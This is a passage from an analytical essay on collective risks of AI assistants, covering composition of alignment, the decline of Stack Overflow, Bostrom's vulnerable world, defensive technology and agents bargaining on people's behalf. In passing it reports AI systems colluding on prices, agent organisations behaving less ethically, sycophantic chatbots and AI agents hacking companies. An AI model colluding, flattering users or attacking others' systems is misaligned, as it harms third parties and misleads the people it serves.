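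In a simpler version, 100 diners each want one of 100 tables, and one assistant reserves three so that its owner can decide later. She gains a choice, and hardly anyone notices. If all the assistants try this, the first 33 hold 99 tables, and 66 of the other 67 diners have nowhere to eat unless someone cancels in time. This is a collective trap because a diner whose assistant limited itself to one table would be more likely to go hungry.

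The restaurants are hypothetical, but Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. They argue that developers train AI systems as if the world around them stayed the same, even though people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response.

Developers usually try to align AI systems one at a time, getting each to act in accordance with human intentions or values. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues more generally that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems needn't be aligned as a group. If developers then align the group, the same problem arises when it interacts with other groups, companies and governments. He also points out that many institutions depend on some tasks being tedious. People could always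 send hundreds of objections to a planning office, but few bothered until AI could write them.

He cites several experiments. In one, Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The organisations achieved business goals better than single models did, but behaved less ethically. In another experiment, agents tended to conform, which could push a population towards views opposite to its members' defaults.

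Großmann concedes that these studies use different definitions of alignment, and that none shows the individual agents started out perfectly aligned. The second point matters because small flaws in each agent might have added up, in which case better training of individual agents could still solve the problem. Theory supports him better than these experiments do. On Braess's road, a flawless navigation app would send every driver over the link and make every journey longer.

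Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt assistants they don't trust, so once billions of people use and scrutinise them, companies must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But users approve of sycophantic chatbots, which is a reason to doubt that their trust shows alignment. Even if he were right, the diners would still have no table, because each assistant would be aligned only with its own user.

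### Needing one another less

People may also lose something when they stop asking one another for help. Programmers used to post questions on the website Stack Overflow, where strangers answered them and anyone could read the answers. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to it. Each programmer who asked ChatGPT probably got a quicker answer. But the exchange was private, so the next person with the same problem couldn't find it, and there was less new material to train future models on.

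In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this worry to whole societies. They compare AI to oil. A government funded by taxes needs educated, healthy and reasonably contented workers, while one funded by oil can neglect them. If AI could do most work, companies and governments would have less reason to invest in people, and people would lose the bargaining power they get from being able to withhold their labour.

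Norway is an exception to the oil comparison, since it is rich in oil and treats its citizens well. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on what rights people have secured by the time others stop needing them. The argument also relies on AI replacing most labour, but Zuckerberg predicts that AI will create more jobs than it destroys.

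Something similar could happen among neighbours. A man who asks his assistant how to fix a tap doesn't have to visit the retired plumber next door. If that visit would have started a friendship, neither man will know, so the exit argument is weak here. But needing others less may also free people to choose their company, including people who now depend on neighbours or relatives who treat them badly. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

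### Dangerous power in many hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers users who mean harm, unlike those discussed so far. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

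His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at governing itself globally. This could happen even if very few people are murderous. If a billion people have such a weapon and one in ten million would use it, there are 100 attackers. Even if the police have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Here the variety of human motives, which the diversity argument treats as a protection, is the source of the danger.

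Bostrom also describes a black ball that requires no attackers, a technology that tempts very many people to do something slightly harmful. He imagines a world where the climate is far more sensitive to carbon, so that ordinary people driving and heating their homes would cause a global catastrophe, much as Hardin's herders ruin their shared pasture by each adding animals.

Bostrom describes an extreme remedy, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials step in when software detects dangerous activity. He doesn't claim that his hypothesis is true or recommend building this system now, and he warns that a despot could use it to stay in power forever.

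Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offered an alternative in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thinks a central authority with that much power would be one of the greatest dangers. He proposes developing defensive technologies faster than offensive ones, and favours defences that work without anyone having to decide who the bad people are. Clean indoor air, early detection of new diseases and quick vaccines would make a pathogen less dangerous whoever released it, and secure software would do the same for hacking.

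Zuckerberg and Buterin disagree mainly about how often defence can keep up. In Zuckerberg's example, giving a lawyer to each side restores the balance. But owning a pathogen doesn't protect anyone from someone else's, so distributing that power equally only adds possible attackers. Buterin's approach can help even against pathogens, though individuals left to themselves will probably buy too little clean air, just as parents would buy too little disease resistance. In a 2025 follow-up, he accepted that a more central measure might be needed as a last resort, namely the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

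Cybersecurity supports Zuckerberg's argument better, since defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find and repair weaknesses. He cites Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and used widely available ones to repair its systems after a recent attack. But the attackers were AI agents made by OpenAI. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he published his statement days after one of Meta's own models hacked another company.

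He is more cautious about biology, where he admits there are few precedents to learn from. He would have governments control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of new treatments, and would change his approach if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for such examples before changing approach is reasonable for a risk that starts small, but the first engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.

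Better alignment wouldn't remove this danger and might increase it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that an AI system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants something terrible. If several people had a powerful enough system of this kind, any of them could try to use it to dominate everyone else. They think that some alignment methods could avoid making misuse easier, but that many current ones probably don't. A system that refused dangerous requests would be safer, though it would no longer pursue whatever goal its user chose.

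### Agents that bargain

Assistants might make people's choices more harmful to one another, but they might also help people reach agreements. Coase showed that people will often settle a harm between themselves when bargaining costs little. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could make this possible for millions of people, because each agent could use its owner's preferences to negotiate all day at almost no cost.

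Suppose a street festival is worth £3,000 to its organiser, and the noise costs each of 200 households £10, or £2,000 in total. The organiser could compensate every household and still be £1,000 better off. But if negotiating with each household takes £15 worth of time, the talks cost £3,000, which is more than the £1,000 gain. Today the council either bans the festival or lets it go ahead without asking the neighbours. If AI agents could negotiate for 5 pence a household, the talks would cost £10, every household would get its £10, and the organiser would still be £990 better off.

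Agents might help with some collective traps as well. Suppose a student would be willing to leave TikTok if 30 of her friends did. She could tell her agent so without admitting it to anyone. If enough of her friends had told their agents the same, the agents could arrange for all of them to leave on the same day. The "Wait Until 8th" pledge already works like this for parents, but someone had to invent and advertise it.

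Someone must first decide who has which rights. If residents have no right to quiet, easy bargaining makes it profitable to be a nuisance. A man could have his agent ask every household in the street for £5 in return for not playing the drums at midnight, even if he owned no drums. Krier leaves it to governments to define and enforce such rights, and to forbid the most dangerous activities outright. Agents that make bargaining easier also make collusion easier, so the law would still have to stop the rival bakers from fixing the price of bread.

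The agents must also be honest with one another. A household that loses £10 from the noise has a reason to claim £100. If enough households do this, the organiser cancels a festival that everyone could have gained from. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation secret, and either might value the item more, no voluntary bargaining method can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless someone else puts in money. Faster negotiation doesn't remove this limit. Agents might help if they could examine another household's private information, confirm the claim and then delete what they had seen, but people would have to trust them to do so.

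Honesty towards the owner is just as important. PPC Land notes that Zuckerberg's 2026 statement never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59 billion in the second quarter of that year. The publication asks whose goals would prevail when a customer's agent met Meta's advertising system. An agent can also serve its owner badly through incompetence. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built an artificial market called Magentic Marketplace, in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. The buyers tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product.

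*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi, John Horton and three others, is more cautious than Krier. They expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, negotiating and enforcing contracts, but also to cause congestion, because people will apply for every job or bid for every flat if their agents can do it without effort. They consider the overall effect on people's welfare an open question.

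Even when agents are honest and rights are clear, the agents can bargain only with what their owners have. A retired banker might demand at least £200 to put up with the festival, while a cleaner on night shifts accepts £10 because she needs the money, even though she loses more sleep. A market would then move the festivals to her street. Meta plans an auction to divide computing power among paying users according to what people "collectively find most valuable", but what people will pay in an auction depends on how much money they have. If the banker can also afford a better agent, he may get £200 for noise that would have earned her £10. Krier's proposal therefore works best among people with similar means and similar agents. Otherwise someone would have to give the cleaner more money, a stronger right to quiet or a better agent before the bargaining began, and the agents could not decide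 themselves how much she should get.
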